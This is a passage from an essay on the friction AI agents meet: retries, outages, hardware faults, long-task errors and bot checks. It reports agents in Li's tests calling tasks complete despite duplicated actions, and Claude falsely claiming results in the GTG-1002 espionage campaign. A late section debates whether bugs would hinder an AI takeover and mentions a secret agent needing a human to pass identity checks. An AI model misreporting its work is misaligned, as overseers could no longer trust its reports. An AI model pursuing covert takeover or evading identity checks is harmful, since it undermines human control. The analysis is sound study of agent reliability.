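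Keys therefore solve the problem of a lost reply only if the service accepts them and the agent uses them correctly. The agent must attach the key before it knows whether anything will go wrong, and the service must store it for as long as a retry might arrive. Somebody also has to decide what counts as the same order. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a block of time. If the agent intended two identical payments within one block, they would share a key and the service would make only one of them. If the agent recomputed the key for a retry in the next block, the key would change and would no longer prevent a duplicate payment.

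If a service offers no keys, the usual fallback is reconciliation, which means comparing one's own records with the other side's. This can confirm that a payment has gone through, but a missing record does not prove that the payment never will. End-of-day reconciliation may also find a duplicate payment only after it has been made. The payer then needs a refund, which the supplier may be slow to grant.

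Li found that unreliable records can be worse than none. Among actions that were unsafe to repeat, his strongest models duplicated about 30% of those they could look up, but only 13% of those that left no record they could consult. When they had no such record, they usually asked a human operator. The simulated operator always knew the answer, but a real one might not be able to get it from the bank either.

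These percentages apply only after a fault has occurred. Li created the faults himself, so his results don't measure how often real services lose replies. Every task told the agents to do everything exactly once. When he removed that instruction, the duplicate rate for slow requests rose from 58% to 71% among the six models he retested. The agents showed no sign of taking more care over actions they could not undo, such as sending an email. In 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate, they reported the task as complete.

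Another standard technique is backoff, in which a program waits longer after each failed attempt, for example one second, then two, then four. Programmers usually add jitter, a random variation in the waiting time, so that thousands of programs do not all retry at once. Backoff gives a temporary fault time to pass, but it does not show whether the agent's original order went through.

A retry can even do harm if the agent can't see it. Many software libraries repeat failed requests automatically. When Li added a layer that did this, with up to three retries and increasing waits, the share of runs with exactly the intended effects fell from 72% to 50%. The layer had already duplicated the action before the model had any sign of a problem.

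### How retries keep a service down

A retry that takes the agent little effort still makes work for the service. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, describes retries as "selfish" because a client that retries takes up more of the server's time to improve its own chances. This does little harm if failures are rare, but if the server is failing because it is overloaded, every retry makes the overload worse.

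Retries multiply in modern services because these consist of layers that call one another. Amazon gives the example of a customer's request that passes through five layers before it reaches a database. If each layer tries three times, one request can become 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, requests to the database. Amazon usually advises retrying in only one layer.

The overload can outlast its cause. Engineers call this a metastable failure, a term from *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021), by Bronson and colleagues. A temporary event, such as a surge in demand, pushes a system into a bad state, and the system's own reactions, such as the retries in a retry storm, keep it there.

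In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. Clients gave up on a request after five seconds and retried up to five times, and up to 150 requests could wait in the queue. The researchers raised demand to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then returned it to 5. Although the server could handle twice the normal demand, it did not recover in the remaining half hour of the simulation.

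The length of the queue explains why. At 10 requests a second, the server takes 15 seconds to work through a queue of 150, so it spends its time answering requests that clients have already given up on and sent again. Retries can turn 5 new requests a second into as many as 30, which keeps the queue full. When the researchers limited the queue to 35, the server recovered because each request waited at most 3.5 seconds and was answered before the client gave up.

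Retry storms also occur in practice. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and described 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. The failures with a reported duration lasted from about ten minutes to more than three days, most commonly between four and ten hours. In over half of the cases, engineers had to turn away or reduce traffic before the service recovered. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud business over a decade were metastable failures.

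Huang and colleagues searched reports of serious incidents for such cases, and they classed some of the 22 as only plausible. Their count therefore does not show what share of ordinary failures is metastable. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes metastability as rare among failures in general but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages.

A retry storm turns a brief failure into one that lasts for hours, so three attempts within a minute count for little more than one in the retry formula. An agent can wait until the next day unless it has an earlier deadline, such as a payment due by five o'clock. Running many copies of the agent does not help if they all depend on the same service, because they fail together and their retries add to the load. For a large bank or cloud provider, though, other customers' retries usually add far more.

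Engineers usually respond to these failures by reducing traffic, but Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that the real problem is the order in which a server handles requests. In their simulation, a server wasted its capacity on retries of requests it had already answered. Exponential backoff, which multiplies the wait after every attempt, eliminated the failure, but they prefer having the server handle new requests before retries because this avoids the extra waiting. Only the service's operator can make that change, and the server must be able to tell a retry from a new request.

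Clients can also limit their own retries. In 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced new retry rules for the software libraries that its customers' programs use to call its services, and scheduled them to become the default in November. Under these rules, a program tries again after a transient error with an average delay of about 25 milliseconds. Each retry uses 14 tokens from a budget of 500, compared with 5 tokens under the previous version of the standard rules. If nothing replenishes the budget, the program stops retrying after 35 retries. An agent that relies on these libraries recovers faster from a brief fault, but during a long outage it loses its automatic retries sooner and has to decide for itself whether to wait, look for another route or give up.

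## Outages and hardware faults

How often an agent has to make that decision depends on how often the services it uses go down. Even without an attack, a service can fail because components wear out, builders cut through cables, programs run under conditions that nobody tested, or maintenance work goes wrong. In 2023 the system that warns pilots of hazards failed, which stopped flights across the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later found that contractors had deleted critical files, though many people had feared a cyberattack, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

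### How dependencies add up

A service's availability is the share of time it works. A service with 99.9% availability is down for nearly nine hours a year. An agent that makes a payment may need ten such services at once, including the AI model it runs on, a cloud provider, its company's login system, the email account that receives a security code, and the bank. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all are working is 0.999<sup>10</sup>, or about 99.0%, so the agent cannot make payments for a total of roughly 3.6 days a year. The table compares this with other arrangements, again assuming 99.9% availability for each service.

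| What the agent needs | Expected downtime per year |
|---|---|
| One service | 8.8 hours |
| All of ten services that fail independently | 3.6 days |
| All of ten services that only ever fail together | 8.8 hours |
| Either of two services that fail independently | 32 seconds |
| Either of two services that share a tenth of their downtime | 53 minutes |

Services tend to fail together when they depend on the same supplier. This helps a task that needs all ten services, because their outages overlap, but it makes a backup less likely to be working when it is needed. Two independent alternatives are both down for about half a minute a year. If a shared cause accounts for a tenth of their downtime, that figure is a hundred times larger.

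Flights at the two main Dallas airports stopped for about five hours in September 2025. American Airlines, citing the FAA, said the cause was two cut fibre-optic cables, which affected both the primary and the secondary data routes, as CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reports. The FAA also blamed its contractor L3Harris for not making sure the backup arrangements worked.

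A planner may not know about a dependency until it fails. When Microsoft's email service went down in November 2026, some Australian clinics went back to paper prescriptions. The president of the Australian Medical Association explained in HeadTopics' *Microsoft outage lasting 18 hours disrupts millions* that the clinics' prescribing software did not run on email, but doctors had to confirm their identity through a Microsoft-supported email account to log in. An agent that logs in to other people's websites has to confirm its identity this way too.

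An average also doesn't show how long each outage lasts. A service with 99.9% availability could be down for 86 seconds every day, which would hardly affect an agent that retries, or for one working day each year.

### Three outages in November 2026

Three large American systems failed within five days in November 2026. The first was Microsoft 365, which includes the email program Outlook and the messaging program Teams. According to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), Exchange Online, the service behind Outlook's email, was down worldwide from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day. A service with 99.9% availability would take 2.7 years to accumulate that much downtime.

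ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) reprints a statement in which Charles Lamanna, an executive vice president at Microsoft, named three causes of the outage. In July, Microsoft began installing a change on the gateway servers that receive requests for many of its services. The change contained a fault that could make a server stop responding under certain loads, but it caused no trouble for more than three months. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams moved to this gateway from another one, which added load. Nearly 14% of the gateway's servers were also out of service for an unrelated reason.

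Microsoft had tested the servers under load, but mostly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the fault was worse on newer machines with more cores. The tests therefore differed from the real system in the respect that mattered, much as Bun's debug builds differed from its release builds.

Microsoft's systems automatically sent traffic from servers that had stopped responding to healthy ones, which then failed as well. Barriers between regions should have contained the damage, but they failed for a separate reason that Microsoft's preliminary report did not explain, according to Infobae's *Un error de julio que nadie detectó causó la caída de Microsoft* (2026). At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

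Rollback was little help at first because, Lamanna wrote, the usual tools could not quickly undo a change that was months old. Servers that restarted received the accumulated traffic all at once and failed again. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) describes how engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the fix, restart it again and put it back. Published accounts disagree on some details, such as whether the 80% refers to all the gateway's servers or only those in North America, but they agree on the main cause.

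Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages. Undelivered messages waited in queues, and the company doubled how long its servers would keep trying to deliver them, from 24 to 48 hours. The delay was a bigger problem for a lawyer with a filing deadline than for someone whose email could wait a day.

On 13 November the FAA halted nearly all departures in the United States for about five hours. L3Harris had been replacing a copper connection with fibre at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The FAA explained in MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* that the network then received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and its older equipment became unstable. Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, although some radar feeds and frequencies kept working.

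Officials said L3Harris had installed the same kind of device on the network at least 68 times before without problems. WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* reports testimony by the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, that a technician tried and failed to install this one on 21 October. The technician returned on 13 November, did not know that the fibre line had a fault, and "ultimately forced it through". If the line was already faulty in October, this was a persistent failure, and the second attempt did far more damage than the first.

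The companies involved dispute who was responsible:

- L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router.
- Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new device, says it worked as L3Harris had configured it. Its chief executive added that someone had enabled a feature the device did not need, as AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* reports.
- Cisco, which made the older routers, wrote in an internal analysis that L3Harris had put devices with this feature in the wrong part of the network and was slow to detect the instability.

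Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* describes Cisco's analysis and a further dispute over L3Harris's logs. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the company had refused to hand them over, and L3Harris said it had given full access to them. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate. When Bedford testified on 1 December, the FAA was still evaluating a preliminary analysis of the cause.

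JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, had trouble processing transactions on 16 November. It blamed "a software bug in on-premise hardware systems" and said it had no evidence of a cyberattack, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports 'software bug' is disrupting transactions*. Transactions were posting normally by about 6.30 that evening, Eastern Time. Citing Fox Business, Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports that an unnamed FBI official gave a more specific cause, a software release that the bank had rolled out that morning. Chase did not say in its public statements which systems failed or how many customers were affected.

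If the FBI official is right, all three outages followed a change made by the operator or its contractor. More such changes may be coming. The Russian magazine Profile reports that Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, expects further outages for several months because companies now find and patch security flaws faster. AI is one reason for the faster pace. If Krebs's forecast is correct, AI is currently increasing friction for everyone who works through software, including AI agents.

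### After the service returns

Friction can continue after the outage that caused it ends. The city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, closed its online counters during the Microsoft failure, so residents could not submit certain applications online and could pay bills only in person. Exchange Online came back early on Saturday morning, New Zealand time, but the council kept the counters closed through the weekend. It then reopened them one by one after checks, and they were working again by Monday afternoon. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* uses the case to argue that only the customer can establish which work went through, even if the supplier reports that its systems are healthy.

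The online counters stayed closed for more than two days after an outage of about one day. The weekend may explain some of that time, but an organisation with many half-finished transactions also faces the lost-reply problem in each one. An AI could probably reconcile the records faster than a clerk could, but it would still have to wait if the other side's records were incomplete or its staff were at home.

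Institutions can also reduce the disruption an outage causes. Brazil's National Council of Justice suspended procedural deadlines nationwide for 12 and 13 November because lawyers could not reliably receive the email codes they needed for digital filing. An AI agent with an honest purpose would benefit from such allowances as much as a lawyer would.

### When the AI service is down

Most agents also depend on the company that runs their model. During an outage, the program around the model can store incoming work and try again later, but nothing makes decisions in the meantime.

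On 3 September 2026, users had trouble with Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini at the same time. Protos' *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* reports that OpenAI was trying to fix problems with 15 of its services, and that Anthropic listed several of its models as affected. Grok's operator was also investigating, and Cursor's developer said the programming tool's cloud agents were affected too. Gemini's case is less certain, because Google's status page showed no problems while Downdetector, a website where users report faults, had received hundreds of complaints.

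If the four services failed independently, such a coincidence would be very rare. A shared supplier could explain it, as could users leaving one service and overloading the next, but Protos does not identify a common cause. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on Microsoft's services, and the November failure at Microsoft affected them both.

Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports that major disruption days for AI services rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, as counted by Ookla, the company that owns Downdetector. Ookla defines such a day as one on which a service receives more than ten times its normal daily number of user reports. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini 7, Microsoft's Copilot 3 and ChatGPT 2. The total combines four services over a 90-day quarter, so the 51 days are about 14% of 360 possible service-days.

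This does not mean that the services were unavailable 14% of the time. Calculating availability requires knowing how long each failure lasted and what share of requests failed. A twenty-minute outage during the working day may produce as many reports as one that lasts all night. The number of reports also depends on how many people use a service and how readily they complain. If Ookla calculated "normal" from a period when a service had fewer users, growth alone would make the threshold easier to cross. The rise from 6 to 51 is large enough to suggest that reliability got worse, but it does not show by how much.

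Users also cannot always tell which system has failed. During the Chase outage, Downdetector had about 2,000 reports for Bank of America and more than 1,000 each for Wells Fargo and U.S. Bank by early afternoon, and news agencies named all four banks. International Business Times' *Chase Bank Outage* explains that reports about other banks could have come from customers who used the payment network Zelle to pay someone at Chase and saw the delay in their own bank's app. U.S. Bank said its systems were not directly affected, and Bank of America said its Zelle payments were running normally. Wells Fargo is harder to judge because two broadcasters reported a notice on its website that online banking was unavailable.

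An operator can see its own error rates, but it also decides what counts as an incident on its status page, so a fault that affects only some customers may never appear there. An agent can get a more useful figure by recording its own failed requests, because those are the failures that affect its operation.

### Faulty processors

When a computer's hardware fails, the machine usually stops or reports an error, and the operator can move its work elsewhere. In silent data corruption, however, a processor returns a wrong answer and gives no sign of the error.

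In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues traced files that went missing after decompression at Facebook, now Meta, to one core of one processor. The decompression program first calculated each file's expected size. The faulty core calculated 1.1<sup>52</sup> correctly but returned 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1<sup>53</sup>. Because of such errors, the program treated some files as empty and did not write them. Tests across hundreds of thousands of machines found hundreds of processors with similar faults.

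*Cores That Don't Count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar problem at Google, with a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. One core consistently made an error when encrypting data and reversed it when decrypting them, so the data looked intact as long as the same core did both. Decrypting them on any other machine produced gibberish.

These faults slightly weaken the case for determinism, since the same program with the same input can give different results on different machines. Repeating the calculation on the faulty core may repeat the error, so an agent has to check its work on other hardware, but it has no particular reason to suspect a hardware fault. The error can therefore make the operation fail. But most machines do not have a faulty core, and wrong answers from the agent itself are probably a much larger problem.

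Ordinary hardware faults become frequent when thousands of processors have to work together. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 graphics processors, or about one every three hours. It attributed roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and only six to silent data corruption. The system still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

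Failure rates depend on the size of the job. Kokolis and colleagues (2024) studied two of Meta's research clusters in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*. Jobs on 8 GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days before a failure, and jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for 7.9 hours. A job that needs 128 times as many GPUs should fail 128 times as often, which would be every 8.9 hours, close to the measured figure.

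Most agents resemble small computing jobs more than large training runs. In a training run, all the processors have to stay synchronized, so a single fault can stop the whole job. A thousand copies of an agent on separate machines would suffer many hardware failures between them, but each failure would stop only the copies on one machine.

### Moving the work elsewhere

Software can often recover from these failures because it is easy to move to another machine. If an agent's instructions and records are stored away from the failed machine, an operator can restart the agent on a different one, often within minutes. Google's report on its model *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes fast recovery even in a large training run. When some of the processors failed, the system continued on the rest and lost only tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more.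 It ran at about 97% of its normal speed until the failed group recovered.

Switching suppliers can also be quick with preparation. A developer with accounts at two AI companies can have the program send requests to the second when the first is down. The replacement model may use the agent's tools differently, though, so the developer needs to test it beforehand.

The other supplier must also have enough spare capacity. Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint recovered early from the Microsoft outage because their traffic could move to other infrastructure, but Exchange Online's traffic could not move because there was too little capacity. Switching may itself cause problems. Teams had switched to the gateway 15 hours before the outage as a routine step to keep the service running, and this helped bring the gateway down.

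Whatever the supplier holds for the agent usually cannot move in time. A Chase customer could open an account at another bank, but the money would still be at Chase. A company can set up a new email address within minutes, but its correspondents will keep writing to the old one, and websites will keep sending security codes there. Organisations that ran Microsoft's software on their own servers were partly spared in November, according to HeadTopics' *Microsoft restores service after global outage disrupted Microsoft 365 for 24 hours*, but they had chosen that setup long before the outage. Some analysts doubt that other customers will leave Microsoft, because replacing its tools would cost so much.

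In November, many people got round the outage by doing things offline. Hamilton's residents paid at the counter, doctors wrote on paper, and some offices went back to fax machines. Staff at NHS Supply Chain, which supplies England's hospitals, could phone customers while their orders were delayed. An agent that acts only through software has fewer of these alternatives. It may be able to phone someone with a synthetic voice, but it has to find a person to pay at a counter.

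## Errors the AI agent makes on long tasks

An agent can also fail while every service it uses is working, for example by misreading a receipt. A low test score does not show whether the agent or the environment was at fault, because a task is left unfinished whether a website ignores a click or a model clicks in the wrong place. This difference matters for forecasts because better models should make fewer errors of their own but will not prevent faults in the environment, such as builders cutting through cables.

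### Same tasks, different model

Researchers can separate failures caused by the agent from those caused by the environment by changing the model and keeping the environment fixed. If the new model completes tasks that the old one failed, the tasks were possible, and the earlier failures were largely due to the agent.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The agents use a real desktop, but the researchers run their own versions of 31 websites, including an email service and a bank, so layouts do not change and no site blocks automated visitors. With one action per step, Qwen 3.7-Plus fully completed 2.8% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 8.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 18.5%. When Opus 4.8 could take several actions per step, it completed 20.6%, the best result at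 the benchmark's launch in June 2026.

Every model used the same websites, so most of the gap between 2.8% and 18.5% must come from the agents. The comparison is weaker evidence about the tasks that Opus 4.8 failed. But two annotators worked through each task from beginning to end before the researchers accepted it, so most of those failures look like agent errors too.

The test can mislead if the environment has faults that a better model can work around. Suppose a website ignores one click in ten. A model that looks at the screen and clicks again will score higher than one that doesn't, although the fault is the website's. Equal scores don't rule out model error either, because the models may share a weakness. A strict scoring program may also reject correct work over a harmless difference in formatting. *OSWorld 2.0* looked for this problem and tried to remove it.

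Some failures are hard to attribute to either the agent or the interface, even with the full record of a run. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) mentions phone agents that can identify the right item on the screen but still fail because they get its position slightly wrong. A larger button might prevent this failure, but the failure counts as an agent error because the button works as designed.

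A fair comparison between agents also requires everything else to stay the same. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) ran a Qwen model on the same 108 tasks as the original tests, but let it run commands directly as well as click and type. The Qwen model also replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the user who answers the agent's questions and as the judge of some of the results. A change in score could therefore come partly from a more helpful user or a more lenient judge.

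### How one error spreads

The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* could mostly operate the programs. They failed because they lost track of requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, or did not check their work. Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available partial credit in its best configuration but finished only about a fifth of the tasks.

For the expense claim, the agent has to read the company's rules, match receipts with emails and bank records, and find the employee's details in an old report. Suppose it misreads a receipt for £84 as £34 and writes £34 in its notes. It then works from the notes, so it enters £34 in the form, includes it in the total and explains that total to the accounts department. At the end it compares the form with its notes, finds that they match, and reports success.

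If an agent misreads a figure on a receipt and copies it into its notes and then into a form, the mistake can be found only by checking the receipt. An agent that retries from its notes will repeat the mistake, because the wrong figure is still there, but it may read the figure correctly if it starts again from the receipt. A rollback therefore has to include the agent's notes as well as the form.

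Agents seldom look for their own mistakes. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that the models it analysed spent less than 7% of their activity on recovering from errors or repairing them. More steps did not help GPT-5.5, which completed about 14% of the tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500.

Some errors also do damage that the agent cannot repair by trying again. One agent uploaded a project to GitLab, a code-storage platform, and exposed a secret access key in one of the files. Deleting the file would not help if somebody had already copied the key. Another agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 megabytes of disk space left, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk.

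In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to carry out much of a real espionage campaign. Claude sometimes claimed results it did not have, such as login details that did not work or important discoveries that were actually public information. The attackers therefore had to check its output.

The agent itself caused this friction, not an outage or a defender, and checking its work used up some of the time that automation had saved. But the friction did not stop the campaign, since Anthropic reported that a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

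### Ord's half-life

A longer task gives an agent more opportunities to make an error. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research organisation METR, measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, and measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it, though the agent may need much less time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

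These figures mostly reflect agent errors. METR often has to restart runs because its testing system breaks or a task needs fixing, so the results leave out some friction that a live operation would meet.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time. If λ is this failure rate, the agent completes a task of length *t* with probability

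*S*(*t*) = e<sup>−λ*t*</sup> = 2<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>

where *T* is the agent's 50% horizon. Ord calls *T* a half-life because the chance of success halves whenever the task gets longer by *T*. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Setting *S*(*t*) equal to a required success rate *q* gives the longest task the agent can do at that rate, *T* × ln *q* / ln 0.5. For 80% success this is about a third of *T*, and for 99% it is about a seventieth.

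The formula follows from the same arithmetic that Ding and Wang use, in which every step has to succeed. They apply it to faulty responses from websites, whereas Ord takes it as a sign that agents recover poorly from their own mistakes.

The formula, which has one adjustable parameter, fitted METR's data for six agents about as well as METR's own curve, which has two. It fitted some agents better and others worse. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do 59-minute tasks at 50% success and 15-minute tasks at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. The formula gives 0.32. Ord did not carry out a formal statistical comparison, and he warned that the pattern might not hold for other kinds of task.

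Human success rates did not fit the formula. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant failure rate would predict about 6% for the 12-hour ones, but they completed more than 20%. People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes. The sample also mixed people of different abilities, which would flatten the curve even if each person had a constant failure rate.

### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

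In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord stopped assuming a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, *S*(*t*) = e<sup>−(*t*/*s*)<sup>*k*</sup></sup>, where *s* sets the scale and *k* sets how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

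The choice of curve makes a large difference when failures are unacceptable. The table applies both formulas to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Required chance of success | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

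METR's time-horizon estimates for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, are at least 16 hours at 50% success and about 3 hours at 80%. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The 80% figure is closer to the right-hand column.

The bottom row is much less certain than the others. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data similarly well, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's. An operation with no room for error may need success rates at which nobody has measured these agents.

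Zhao (2026) objects in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves cannot show whether the failure rate falls during a task, because they compare different tasks, some of which are harder per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the rest. It will complete about 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. Extrapolating from the one-hour result at a constant failure rate would give less than 4% for the ten-hour tasks, so the failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

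Zhao's solution is to compare repeated runs of a task with single runs of a task twice as long. If the failure rate is constant, completing the shorter task twice in a row is as hard as completing the longer one once. The longer task is easier if the failure rate falls during a task, and harder if it rises. The comparison can therefore show whether the rate rises or falls, even when tasks differ in difficulty.

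Zhao found no clear evidence in METR's data of a falling error rate for any model. In the older of two data sets, the five strongest models all showed signs of a rising error rate. Results from the newer set were mixed, and the signs of a rising rate disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

This is weak evidence for a rising rate. It depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, such as the mix of easy and hard tasks being the same at every length. Zhao is also the preprint's only author, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, though Zhao reports personally checking the results. Even if the rate does rise, the reason could be either that errors build up during a task or that tasks that take people longer are disproportionately hard for AI. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by running an experiment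 that stops the same task at several points.

How someone should organise a long operation depends on why the agent fails. If errors build up, dividing the work into short parts and checking each against the original documents should help. This would help less if some tasks are beyond the agent. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Better checking might help with some of the mixed cases, but the tasks it always failed probably need a different method or a better model.

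### How fast agents are improving

METR's estimate of the best model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) it can complete half the time, rose from about an hour in early 2025 to at least 16 hours in May 2026. That is four doublings in roughly 13 months. The 207-day doubling time in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), would have produced fewer than two. The 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes to about 3 hours.

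METR switched to a larger task set during this period, so the first and last figures are not exactly comparable. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the larger set, the results generally fell within the earlier margins of error. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is not an independent check because the two sets share 155 tasks, by Zhao's count.

Agents have improved partly because they recover better from mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's researchers read a sample of failed runs by GPT-4 and a later model, and found that the later model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating it. They also found that agents still struggled when they received no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information without prompting.

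Office work has both of these features, which may explain why agents do much worse at it. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, a newer model than GPT-5, completed only 20–24% of the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed a task of more than 163 minutes. Stronger models have appeared since June, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now, but a horizon measured on software tasks is a poor guide to how long an agent can handle someone's expenses.

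OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, in its own work, over half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. This is not an error rate, because a person may have intervened only to answer a question, and the figure leaves out failed tasks. Agents working against the wishes of the people around them would not have that help.

### Whether early AGI would be full of bugs

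Some sceptics of AI takeover expect errors like these to protect people from the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability across most intellectual work. They argue that all complex software has bugs and all people have mental flaws, so an AGI will probably have both. Its developers will remove the flaws that spoil its normal work but may never discover the others. Bobby Fischer, a world chess champion, believed wild conspiracy theories, but they did not make him worse at chess. Similarly, an AGI might write excellent software and still make elementary mistakes in running a secret worldwide operation, for which it has no training examples.

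The usual reply is that developers will have fixed most of a system's serious faults over successive versions before one works well enough to be dangerous. That version would also know it had weaknesses, so it could avoid plans that those weaknesses would undermine, or wait until it had learned more.

The sceptics answer that an AI needs far less ability to attempt a takeover than to succeed at one. If so, failed attempts by weaker systems would come first and warn everyone. Their critics doubt the gap would last long, pointing out that Go programs went from beating some good players to beating the best in the world within months.

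METR's trend supports the critics on work that developers can test automatically. The best model of early 2025 completed one-hour software tasks about half the time, and such tasks are now well within the length that models complete 80% of the time. The failures in *OSWorld 2.0* fit the sceptics' view that competence in one field does not guarantee competence in another, but scores there also rise from one model to the next, so these agents' mistakes are not evidence of a permanent limit.

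The claim that an AI would know its own weaknesses has less support. Agents guessed when they could have asked the user, Claude gave the GTG-1002 attackers login details that did not work, and in Li's tests most of the agents that duplicated an action reported the task as complete. An agent cannot plan around errors it does not notice. The evidence so far supports the sceptics, though agents could improve because developers have a strong commercial reason to fix this problem.

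Like Elkus's objection, though, their argument is weaker for operations that can absorb failures, as the GTG-1002 campaign did with human help.

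## Websites that check for a human user

An agent that makes no mistakes can still fail because a website blocks programs. Companies design most web pages for people, and many try to block programs because they can copy a site's prices, register thousands of fake accounts, guess passwords or buy up concert tickets in seconds. Some companies also earn money from advertising, which programs don't look at. An honest shopping agent meets the same barriers because companies often can't distinguish it from the programs they want to stop.

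### From the page layout to the phone number

Suppose a woman asks an agent to sell her bicycle on an online marketplace where she has no account. The agent may first have trouble finding the button for new listings, because the marketplace has moved it or shows it in different places to different visitors. Then a pop-up covers the page to ask about cookies or offer a newsletter. Neither obstacle is aimed at programs. People deal with them in seconds, so the designers had little reason to make them easier for software. An agent in Paris may also meet a cookie banner that an agent in Chicago does not, because EU rules can require one.

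A login keeps strangers out of an account. It stops an agent only if the agent lacks the password or the security code. The owner can provide both, so a login mainly obstructs agents that work unattended.

A bot check is designed to block programs. Some checks present a small puzzle, called a CAPTCHA, and others use technical signs and behaviour to detect programs. A rate limit, which caps the number of requests a visitor can make in a given time, is also deliberate, but it applies to people as well as programs. It usually causes only a temporary failure because the agent can wait until the limit resets.

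Before it pays out money, the marketplace may ask for a photograph of the seller's passport and a phone number where it can send a code. These checks tie the account to a person and make fake accounts harder to create. An AI has no passport, so it needs a person or a company to take responsibility for the account. The bicycle's owner can photograph her passport and pass on the code, but an agent working in secret would have to find someone else to do this. This illustrates Elkus's point that a planner without hands depends on other people.

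Changing layouts and pop-ups therefore count as friction from the medium. When the marketplace asks for a login or a passport, that is friction from an intermediary. A bot check counts as friction from an opponent, even if the AI's errand is harmless.

### Everyday tasks on live websites

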